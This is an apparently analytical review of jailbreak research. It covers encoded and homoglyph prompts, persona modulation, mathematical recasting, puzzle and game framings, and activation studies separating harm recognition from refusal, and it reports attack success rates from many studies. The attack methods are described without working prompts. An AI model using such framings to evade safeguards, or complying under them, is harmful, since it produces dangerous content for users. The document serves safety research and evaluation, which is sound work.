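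The homoglyph gap rose by 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38). Refusals of harmful homoglyph requests fell by five, which could be chance (p = 0.06). Without harmless requests, the test would have shown no change or a slight decline instead of an improvement. Lambert and colleagues' own average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 85.5 across the same stages.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the plain and encoded gaps rose by almost the same amount, so the encoded gap remained about 0.35 smaller. The encoded gain looks less favorable on the log-odds check. A general decline in readiness to refuse, large enough to cut refusals of harmless homoglyph requests from 79% to 48%, would cut refusals of harmful ones from 99% to about 96%, and the actual figure was 94%. The later stages may therefore have made Tülu less ready to refuse without making it better at recognizing harm in homoglyph text.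 Users would still benefit, since the model answered many more harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues made a related mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. Without plain-text results for comparison, they interpreted a drop in refusals of harmless encoded requests as a sign that training was repairing the damage done by the encoding. They withdrew that conclusion when they found a similar drop for plain-text requests.

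The stages test competing objectives only weakly, because the encoded prompts contained no format rule for the model to follow. Tülu's score on a benchmark of precise instruction following rose from 72.8 to 82.4, while refusals of harmful requests fell by four points in plain text and five with homoglyphs. Better instruction following therefore did not make encoding noticeably more effective.

### Errors in judging and a withdrawn analysis

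Zhang and colleagues measured refusal rates with an AI judge, GPT-5 mini, which they told to count echoes and irrelevant replies as refusals. When they gave it 1,500 replies consisting only of encoded text, it classified every one as a refusal. Two other AI models labeled a sample of 200 replies. One labeled 63% of the judge's "refusals" as echoes or irrelevant text, and the other labeled 49% that way. The study's refusal rate is therefore closer to the share of requests the tested model failed to engage with. The judge was more reliable at detecting whether the tested model engaged at all, with error rates of about 4% to 5% in each direction.

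To limit the effect of the echoes, Zhang and colleagues recalculated each harm gap without them and rejected any result that changed by more than its margin of error. The homoglyph results passed on all four models and at every stage of Tülu's training. Four of the six results for two other encodings in the stage comparison failed.

A separate judge, meant to detect successful jailbreaks, was worse. It falsely reported a jailbreak in 61% to 70% of replies to plain harmless requests. On harmful requests, the jailbreak rate it reported matched the share of replies that weren't refusals, to within a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues therefore report no attack success rates. They list twelve defects in their own methods, six of which made models look safer than they were. They argue that such errors tend to survive because researchers have little reason to look for a fault when they find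 that no attack succeeded.

Because of a design flaw, one test could not show whether the models still represented the harm in encoded requests. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, was trained to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text and then applied to the encoded versions. It worked almost perfectly on all four models, but it had already seen the plain versions of the same requests, so it could have succeeded by recognizing individual requests.

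When Zhang and colleagues tested it on requests it had not seen, its score fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Text length alone scored 0.654, because the harmful requests were longer on average. They withdrew the finding and left open whether encoding removes the information about harm or the models stop using it.

Repeating these controls on commercial systems would be useful, but a separate classifier may also block requests there. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on one set of mostly harmless plain-text prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A rise in refusals of harmless encoded requests could come from either source, and only the model's own refusals are evidence of what it learned in training.

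### Refusing to decode and refusing to answer

Zhang and colleagues' template did not tell the models what to do with the encoded request. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, avoided this ambiguity by asking models only to decrypt the text. They compared harmless texts with encrypted harmful requests and encrypted openings of harmful answers. They treat refusal to decrypt a request as excessive caution, since decrypting it only reveals what someone asked, but refusal to decrypt an answer as desirable, since decrypting it makes the model write unsafe text itself.

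The Caesar cipher results are the easiest to interpret. Each cell gives the share of texts decoded exactly, followed by the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.99 |
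| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 / 0.83 | 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.86 |

Comparing the exact-match and overlap scores helps separate refusals from mistakes. A refusal contains almost none of the original wording, so it lowers both scores, while a small mistake prevents an exact match but leaves most of the overlap. Claude's scores fell together, as if it had refused about a third of the harmful requests and a fifth of the harmful answers. GPT-4o's overlap hardly changed, so most of its lost exact matches were probably small mistakes.

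Maskey and colleagues instead average the results over four ciphers and treat the fall in exact matches as a sign of safety behavior. That average probably overstates refusal. With Atbash, Claude's exact matches fell from 0.90 to 0.58 on harmful requests, but its overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89.

Claude's apparent refusals count against the simplest version of the generalization gap, since its safety behavior carried over to at least some requests in a Caesar cipher. They also show that an expert role does not always prevent refusal. The prompt described the model as an expert codebreaker and included nine worked examples, but the examples were harmless and the prompt contained no instruction to reply in cipher.

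Matched harmless requests would strengthen the comparison. Most of the harmless texts were statements such as headlines and quotations, so Claude may have reacted partly to receiving an encoded instruction. The models are from 2024, and each could read at most a few common ciphers. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a benchmark on which five newer models broke 65% to 86% of the encryption schemes with known practical weaknesses. Maskey and colleagues' test could now be run with many more ciphers, including ones that refusal training is unlikely to have covered.

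## Testing personas and puzzles apart from encoding

Researchers can test a persona or a puzzle separately by adding it to an unencoded request. If the model then gives a harmful answer, encoding can't be the reason. There is strong evidence that personas can elicit harmful answers this way, but the effect depends heavily on which persona the prompt assigns. Puzzles are harder to assess because researchers who add one usually rewrite the request too.

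### Harmful characters in plain language

Persona modulation means steering a model into a character willing to comply with a harmful request. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) tested it on GPT-4, Claude 2 and an open model, Vicuna-33B. All three are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The test used one question for each of 43 categories of harm. Each model gave 45 replies per question with a persona, for a total of 1,935, and 20 per question without one.

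| Harmful replies | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 0.23% | 1.40% | 0.23% |
| With a persona | 42.48% | 61.03% | 35.92% |

One passage swaps the persona figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but the paper's abstract and detailed results agree with the table above.

GPT-4 also served as the judge. Shah and colleagues checked it against 300 replies they had labeled by hand, of which 120 were harmful. Its precision was 0.91 and its recall was 0.66, which means it wrongly flagged about eight harmless replies and missed about 41 harmful ones. The persona rates in the table are therefore probably too low.

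The 1,935 replies provide less information than 1,935 independent replies would, because all 45 in a category answer the same question. The formula from Souly and colleagues gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for 1,935 independent replies, but more than 12 points for 43 independent questions. The wider margin doesn't cast doubt on the rise from 0.23% to 42.48%, but it makes the ranking of the models less certain.

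The 42% figure is also not the rate at which personas overturned refusals, because without a persona the model often had nothing to refuse. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and its safeguards kept it from writing very explicit ones. In the category of promoting sexism, for example, the question asked about the roles of men and women in society, which a model without a persona can answer harmlessly. With a persona, the harmful content came largely from the character's opinions, which the model voiced. In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiment, the requests themselves were harmful, and a persona alone raised compliance only from 13.9% to 17.7%. The two studies used different models and characters, so this comparison is only suggestive.

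The results by category show the same pattern. Averaged over the three models, the rate of harmful responses was 96% for promoting xenophobia and 81% for promoting sexism, but 10% for spreading malware and 3% for encouraging theft. Personas may therefore have changed the attitudes that models expressed more than the practical help they gave. There are exceptions, such as encouraging tax evasion (67%), and each figure comes from a single question.

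Claude 2's high rate is surprising because its predecessor, Claude v1.3, had resisted almost all of Wei and colleagues' role-play prompts. If Anthropic's training against harmful role-play carried over to Claude 2, it did not extend to these characters. Claude 2 had also resisted the cipher-expert role in Yuan and colleagues' no-cipher prompt. The two studies used different questions, but a model can apparently resist one kind of role and accept another.

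### Personas on later models

The persona prompts from 2023 still worked on some open models in January 2026. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave 1,100 persona-question pairs from Shah and colleagues' dataset to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the question was given alone. Another language model judged the replies, and it agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of 200 replies. The dataset includes explicit questions, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack, so mild wording is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the original test.

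A second experiment by Lu and colleagues separated the character from the harmful question. The model first answered an unrelated question in one of 275 assigned roles, and the harmful question came in the next turn. Harmful replies were more common when the role had moved the model's activations further from those of its usual assistant character, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was not the only factor, since the demon role gave more harmful replies than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

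This comparison is some evidence against the view that unfamiliar framing explains the failures attributed to competing objectives. An angel seems about as unusual as a demon, and the two are at a similar distance in the activations, yet they had different effects. Wei and colleagues' results with reversed format rules support the same conclusion. Familiarity may still matter, because a developer could train a model to refuse when it plays a demon, but it isn't enough to predict which roles are dangerous.

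The size of the effect also varies a lot between commercial models. *PersonaHate* (2026), which covers a project to generate hateful text for hate speech research, compares refusals with and without personas over 3,400 prompts per condition. Personas cut refusals from 96.2% to 29.5% on GPT-4o mini, but only from 100% to 79.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% on Claude 3 Haiku. The true drops may be smaller, because the program that counted refusals looked for stock phrases and would miss a refusal in a character's own words.

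Any assigned role may lower refusal somewhat, whatever the character is like. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) raises this possibility after finding that two personas each sharply reduced refusals in a classic psychology task where participants divide rewards between groups. Testing it would require a role without any personality, such as a bare name, which the study did not include.

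### From personas to cipher prompts

Yuan and colleagues' no-cipher condition and Shah and colleagues' results both show that framing can be enough to produce harmful replies when the model has nothing to decode.

A cause that is sufficient in one kind of prompt may have no effect in another. The characters in persona modulation have a motive to give the harmful answer. The role in an expert-persona cipher prompt has only a skill, and the role did little on GPT-4 when Yuan and colleagues made it an expert in English instead of a cipher. A malicious character can change the content the model tends to produce, while a cipher expert mainly leads the model to use a certain format. Evidence about malicious characters is therefore weak evidence about cipher experts, even though both are roles.

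A direct test would use the same set of explicit requests in plain English and in a cipher that the model can read. In each form, the requests would be given with no role, with an expert role, or with a willing character, making six conditions. If the expert role increased the number of harmful answers only in the cipher, its effect would depend on the encoding. If it made no difference in either form, researchers could drop it from the explanation and concentrate on the format rule and the demonstrations. None of the persona studies above includes a cipher, and Yuan and colleagues never varied the role alone.

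### A protective character

A persona can also make a model refuse more. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave models the role of a safety monitor and tested them on 79 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak attempts. Refusals rose from 53.2% to 70.9% in what appears to have been Qwen2.5-7B. Many of these attempts use role-play themselves, so the model was often given a protective character in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a conflicting, harmful one in the user's message. In one published example, the model adopted the user's unrestricted character when it had no protective persona, and refused when it had one.

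Hu, Rostami and Thomason also compared the protective persona with the average of 12 personas, of which it was one. The others were eight subject experts, such as a mathematician and a writer, and three general characters (a critic, a helpful assistant and a compliant one). These are the refusal rates on the same 79 prompts for the three ordinary chat models in the comparison. The figures for Qwen differ slightly from those above, apparently because the baseline here includes the model's default system prompt.

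| Model | No persona | Average of 12 personas | Protective persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.7% | 53.2% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0% | 17.7% | 29.1% |

On average, assigning a role hardly changed refusal. Without the protective persona, Qwen's refusal rate averages about 51.7% across the other 11 personas, roughly three prompts below the baseline. This difference is too small to support the idea that any role seriously weakens refusal, at least for ordinary professional roles on these prompts. However, personas with opposite effects could cancel out in the average, and the paper doesn't report refusal rates for each of these 11.

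The effect of a persona therefore depends mostly on which character the prompt assigns, but also on the model. On JailbreakBench, Mistral refused as often with the protective persona as without it, though the persona slightly increased its refusals on two other sets of harmful requests. Two other models, which had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu, Rostami and Thomason think this later training erased the refusals the models had learned before. A persona can presumably increase refusals only in a model that still tends to refuse.

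The protective persona also included instructions. The full version, about 150 tokens long, told the model to weigh the intent behind a request and to hold firm against harmful ones, which might have worked without any role. A version with little more than a job title raised refusals by 8.9 percentage points, half of the full gain. The title alone may therefore have had some effect, but 8.9 points is only seven prompts, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each model also judged whether its own replies were refusals, which is another weakness.

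### Better judgment or more refusals?

These safety tests of the protective persona included no harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the model became better at recognizing harm or just more likely to refuse any request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) separated these two effects for system prompts in general. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification.

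Their method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to detect something from his or her readiness to report it. Let H be the refusal rate on unsafe requests and F the refusal rate on safe ones. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A larger d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A smaller c means that the model refuses more readily. Unlike the harm gap, H − F, d′ does not shrink just because H is close to its ceiling, provided that the model's behavior fits the theory's assumptions.

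The system prompts mainly changed c, which was 0.553 with prompts that favored answering and 0.302 with prompts that favored refusing. The difference was in the same direction in all 13 models. The average d′ ranged only from 2.25 to 2.46 across the eight families, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Making the instructions more explicit also mainly changed c, which fell from 0.506 to 0.363 as the prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback rule, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

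For example, if d′ stays at 2.36 and c falls from 0.553 to 0.302, the refusal rate rises from about 73% to 81% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones.

The same could be true of the protective persona. Nobody measured how often Qwen refused harmless requests without it, but suppose the figure was 10%. If the rise from 53.2% to 70.9% came entirely from a greater readiness to refuse, the persona would have raised refusals of harmless requests to about 21%. An increase of that size would be easy to miss in a test that contained only harmful prompts.

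Gupta and Tanwisuth varied priorities, not characters, so their result is a reason for caution about the protective persona but doesn't measure its effect. Their evidence on the newest models is also limited. They tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each. The main judge, Llama-3.1-8B, received only the replies, and its labels matched a human rater's on 69% of a small sample after disagreements were adjudicated.

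Some personas do seem to make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Persistent Personas* (2025) finds that models with an assigned persona at first answered more harmful requests than models without one, but also refused more harmless ones. A general change in readiness to refuse can't explain this combination, which Llama also showed with Unicode bold letters. As the conversations went on, the models with personas refused more harmful requests, approaching the rate of models without personas, but in one of the two types of dialogue they also refused more harmless ones. A single-turn test can therefore mislead about how a persona affects a long conversation.

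A full account of personas has to allow for three effects. A harmful character can produce content the assistant would avoid, a protective one can make refusal more likely, and playing a part may make the model less discriminating. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) also reports evidence from model internals that persona and refusal are separate mechanisms that interact.

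### Mathematical notation and mathematical problems

A puzzle gives the model a problem to solve rather than a character to play. If solving it properly means producing harmful material, the model's training to complete tasks may compete with its training to refuse. A puzzle can also disguise the request, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, compared two ways of making a harmful request look mathematical. Surface notation used a fixed rule to add symbols or rearrange the text, but left the original words largely readable. Recasting used a second language model to rewrite the request as a mathematical or physical problem. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, the average attack success rate was 46% for recasting, 11% for surface notation and 10% for requests with no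 encoding.

The average for surface notation comes from only four of the eight models. The next table gives HarmBench success rates by model, averaged over the three versions of each method.

| Model | No encoding | Surface notation | Recast as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 22.9% | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 1.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 10.3% | 58.9% |
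| Llama-3-8B | 4.4% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.0% | – | 35.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.9% | – | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | – | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | – | 61.6% |

On the four models tested with both methods, the averages are 56% for recasting, 11% for surface notation and 8% without encoding. Comparing the two methods on the same models is fairer, and it makes the gap between them wider.

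Surface notation had an effect, but its direction varied by model. The success rate nearly doubled on GPT-4o mini and fell by more than four fifths on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changes that largely cancel out in the average. The odd formatting may have acted as a warning sign for Claude, much as Llama-3.1-8B refused more often when a one-line template indicated an encoding. Mathematical symbols alone clearly don't explain the success of recasting, because on Claude symbols made harmful answers rarer while recasting made them five times as common.

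GPT-5 gave harmful answers less often than all five of the older models, but Gemini 3 Flash, also a recent model, had the highest rate of all. GPT-5's rate was low partly because OpenAI's interface blocked certain biology-related requests before they reached the model. Its advantage was also smaller on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, where recasting succeeded on 42% with GPT-5 and 40% with the much older Vicuna-13B. Vicuna's low figure may have little to do with safety. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita suggest that the model was too weak at mathematics to follow the problems, and their judge had no separate label for misunderstanding.

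### Why recasting is hard to interpret

In their conclusion, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita call the depth of the rewriting the decisive factor. Elsewhere they rightly concede that the gap can't be credited to depth alone, because the two methods also differ in length, complexity and formatting, but the problem goes further than they say.

Recasting changes the wording of the request. A researcher can check whether a model recovered the original sentence from a cipher, but a rewriting model follows no fixed rule, so the original can't be recovered exactly from its output. The rewriting model may replace a blunt phrase with an abstract one, drop a detail or make the purpose vaguer. A target model that answers the new version may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have received a request that looks less harmful to any reader. The judge might still count the answer as a success if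 it served the original purpose.

The instructions around the text also differed. The recast versions came with a role and a task suited to problem-solving, while the surface versions came with a plain instruction to decode the message and respond. The comparison therefore changed the wording, the role and the task together, and either explanation could account for the result. Refusal training probably contains few harmful requests written as proofs, which would be a generalization gap. The recast prompt also set a respectable task that training rewards the model for completing, which fits competing objectives.

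Only the difference in length seems unimportant. The researchers reran 56 combinations of model, method and test set with the prompt written out twice, and the success rate changed by an average of less than half a percentage point. Doubling a prompt does not make it more complex, so this result does not rule out effects from the other differences.

Two further conditions would help separate the effect of the role and task from that of the rewriting. One would put the problem-solving role and task around the request in its original words, as in the scaffold condition. If harmful answers became common, the role and task would explain much of the attack's success. The other would present the rewritten request with only a short instruction to answer it. If success stayed near 46%, the rewriting would be the main cause. Human readers could also rate how harmful the rewritten requests seem, to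 show whether the rewriting had hidden the harm or partly removed it.

### Puzzles that give away the answer

If puzzles worked only by concealing a sensitive word, stating the word openly should restore refusal. *The TIP of the Iceberg* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) provides some evidence on this from prompts that replaced such a word with a small task. On one test question, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers 45% of the time when the prompt offered no hint about the word and 51% when it stated the word. The model refused the same question every time when asked directly, so the puzzle prompt could succeed without hiding the word. On GPT-4o, stating the word lowered the rate from 36% to 17%, and from 9% to zero in another version of the prompt, so concealment did matter for that model.

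Stating the word also makes the task easier, so the success rate of a weak model that had failed to solve the puzzle may rise for that reason alone. For models such as Llama 3.1 70B, the result is still hard to explain by concealment alone. But the wording around the puzzle differed from that of the direct question, and Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of decoding from that of the surrounding context.

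They also varied whether the prompt attributed the request to a third party, with mixed results. With no hint about the word, attribution raised the rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 45% to 72% but lowered it on GPT-4o from 36% to 9%. Berezin and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to resist this well-known style of prompt. If they are right, the same framing can make one model more likely to comply and another more likely to refuse, depending on what each developer's refusal training covered.

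Games add competition to the task. In *GAMBIT*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a competitive game absorbs a model's attention and leaves less of it for judging safety. Their ablation does not isolate the effect of competition, because the step that adds it also adds a role and a set of rules. They also did not measure attention. A better control would keep the role, the rules and the puzzle but remove the opponent and the score. If harmful answers stayed as common, competition would not be needed to explain them, and the result would count as evidence about roles and tasks.

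## Looking inside models for harm recognition and refusal

Researchers can't tell from a refusal rate whether a model missed the harm in a request or recognized it and answered anyway, so they have begun to examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate inside a model, and that some role-play prompts weaken refusal without stopping the model from recognizing the harm. There is much less evidence on encoded text, and most of it comes from requests disguised as code and from separate safety classifiers, not from chat models reading ciphers.

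### How researchers measure a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand activations for every token. To find a direction, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations at the same layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average on harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts

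They usually rescale v to a length of 1, written v̂. For a new prompt with activations h, the score is

score = h · v̂

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so v̂ is (1, 0). A new prompt with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1. Its unusual second number has no effect on the score.

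A score only shows a correlation. If the harmful prompts were longer, the direction might partly measure length. To test for cause, researchers change the activations while the model runs, either pushing them along the direction or removing the part that lies along it, and check whether the model's behavior changes. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known result, from Arditi and colleagues (2024). Removing the refusal direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers often repeat such a test with a random direction to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

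Information that can be read from a model's activations doesn't necessarily control its behavior. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied Falcon-Mamba, a model that passes information between tokens through a running memory instead of attention, which most models use. A simple classifier could detect harm from one component of that memory with a score of 0.95 (0.5 is chance). Yet holding the component constant barely changed how often the model refused (91.7% before and 95.8% after, in a small test of 24 replies).

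### What the two explanations predict

The simplest form of the generalization-gap explanation predicts a low harm score for a harmful request in a cipher, while the competing-objectives explanation predicts a high score without a refusal.

A low harm score is evidence against competing objectives as the main cause. A high score fits either explanation, because the model may recognize the harm but its learned refusal may not carry over. Researchers therefore also need to vary the framing. If adding a format rule stops a refusal without changing the harm score, competing objectives is the better explanation.

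Models often decode a cipher by writing out the message, as GPT-4 did before refusing in one of Wei and colleagues' transcripts. A low harm score just before the reply begins could therefore mean only that the model has not yet decoded the request. For ciphers, researchers also need to measure at the point where the decoded request appears.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its tendency to refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that close the user's turn.

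When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they looked more like those for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. These mistakes suggest that activations at the end of the instruction mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

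*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests whether the model had changed its judgment about the harm by the end of the prompt. The researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Pushing a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which the paper interprets as a sign that the model's judgment had not changed.

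This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence about whether the model represents a request as harmful. "No" is also a natural word for refusing, so the refusal direction would favor it either way. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the same push changed the answer about a plainly harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". The low similarity between the directions supports separate signals more directly. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means the directions are unrelated.

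The refusal signal was generally weak on jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal stayed strong for some kinds of jailbreak. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Qwen2 had evidently kept information about the harm in many of the requests it answered. The test covered persuasion, prompt templates and optimized strings of text, but not ciphers.

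Earlier results were more mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that jailbreaks often weakened the model's harm signal, most of all in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. On Qwen 14B, one persona prompt succeeded 96.88% of the time, although it seemed to weaken the signal less than other jailbreaks. Weakening this signal may help a jailbreak succeed, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

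There is also evidence that recognizing harm and producing it depend on partly separate weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified weights that mattered for producing harmful answers but not much for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. The models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. The separation was not complete, since the altered models also refused more harmless questions, including some about personal finance. Still, the ability to recognize harm evidently does not guarantee that a model will avoid producing it.

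### How three kinds of jailbreak differ

Chua and colleagues used the harm and refusal directions to compare three kinds of successful jailbreaks: persona prompts, requests reworded by another language model, and requests embedded in programming code. They computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The table summarizes the results for Llama-3.1-8B near its final layers. Qwen2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

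| Prompt | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Both strong |
| Harmless request | Weak | Weak | Both weak |
| Persona | Strong | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Strong | Both strong |
| Request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

The persona result is what competing objectives predicts, since the model registered the harm but its refusal signal was low. The code result looks more like a generalization gap, because the model treated the request much like a harmless one before replying. The code case is the closest of the three to an encoded prompt, since both hide the request in an unusual format. But code may leave the words readable, unlike a cipher, and may come with a programming task that adds its own pressure to comply.

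The reworded requests fit neither explanation well, because the model answered them even though their refusal signal was strong. This result contradicts Chua and colleagues' own statement, in one passage, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply. The refusal signal was also strong during the replies to both persona and reworded prompts, while the model was producing harmful text. A high refusal score therefore doesn't mean the model will refuse, and researchers should always report what the model actually did.

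Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can recognize harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the request. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, trained a separate classifier at each position and found that harmful and harmless replies became harder to tell apart as the harmful text grew longer. Both findings can be true if recognition occurs early in the reply and then fades. For a model that decodes a cipher as it replies, the early part would matter particularly because it may be the model's first chance to recognize the request.

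### Training harm recognition and refusal together

Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both signals on harmful prompts. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between a prompt's activations and the two directions, the added training loss for a harmful prompt is

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level. The loss is zero once both similarities reach m. For harmless prompts, the loss instead penalizes any positive similarity. The researchers applied the same idea to activations during the reply, and also trained the model on ordinary refusals.

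They call this coupling, but the formula raises each signal separately and doesn't make one depend on the other. They hope the model will learn to produce the two together. The similarity between the harm and refusal directions rose in the layers they trained, so some coupling seems to have occurred.

The table gives attack success rates before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, and after coupling. Fine-tuning and coupling used the same data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the added losses. The last row gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

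| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests | 47.0% / 4.7% / 6.0% | 74.8% / 15.7% / 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% / 3.7% / 1.0% | 72.8% / 27.5% / 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% / 9.0% / 1.0% | 63.7% / 9.0% / 1.0% |
| Requests in code | 35.0% / 45.5% / 29.0% | 41.7% / 50.5% / 34.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10.9% / 23.9% / 3.5% | 9.1% / 33.9% / 2.6% |

On reworded requests, coupling did little better than ordinary fine-tuning. Its main advantage was making the models safer without making them refuse more harmless prompts on this test. It also performed much better on persuasion in Qwen and on nested fiction in both models.

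Requests in code remained the hardest to defend against. Ordinary fine-tuning made both models more vulnerable to them, and coupling reduced their success rate by only six to eight percentage points. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens existing signals, and prompts in code produced almost no harm or refusal signal to strengthen. This is reasonable evidence that the models failed to recognize the harm, at least in the way they represent it for plain text.

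The limit is not fixed, however. Combining coupling with preference training lowered the success rate of code prompts to 6.0% on Llama and 19.0% on Qwen. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, coupling alone lowered the success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%. The larger model was more vulnerable than the small one before training but benefited more from it, perhaps because it was better at interpreting the code and so gave the training a stronger harm signal to build on. Chua and colleagues did not test that explanation, and none of their attacks used a cipher.

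### Adding a compliant persona directly

Persona prompts change the text a model reads, which makes it hard to tell whether the character or the unfamiliar wording weakens refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026) avoids this problem by changing the model's activations instead of its prompts. The researchers computed a compliant persona direction from the difference between the model's activations under instructions to be compliant and under instructions to be the opposite. They then added this direction at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B while the model responded to 313 harmful requests.

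| Change to the activations | Refused | Complied | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona direction added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

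The researchers conclude that the model still computed a refusal but did not express it. Removing the persona direction brought refusals back, while removing a random direction had no effect. Strengthening the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona direction entered, left refusals at 2.6%, but strengthening it in later layers raised them to between 42.8% and 65.5%. This suggests that the persona direction acts on refusal late, after the model has processed the request.

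The experiment's design partly guarantees that conclusion. The direction was added at layer 20, so the earlier layers processed each request as they normally would, at least until the model began to write. Any recognition of harm in those layers was therefore bound to remain. The experiment shows that a change in later layers can be enough to prevent refusal, but it doesn't show that a persona prompt produces such a change.

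The recovery to 96.8% is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers added and removed the direction at the same layer and so largely undid their own intervention. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 is a better test. This restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. The effect therefore still depended on the persona direction two layers after the researchers added it.

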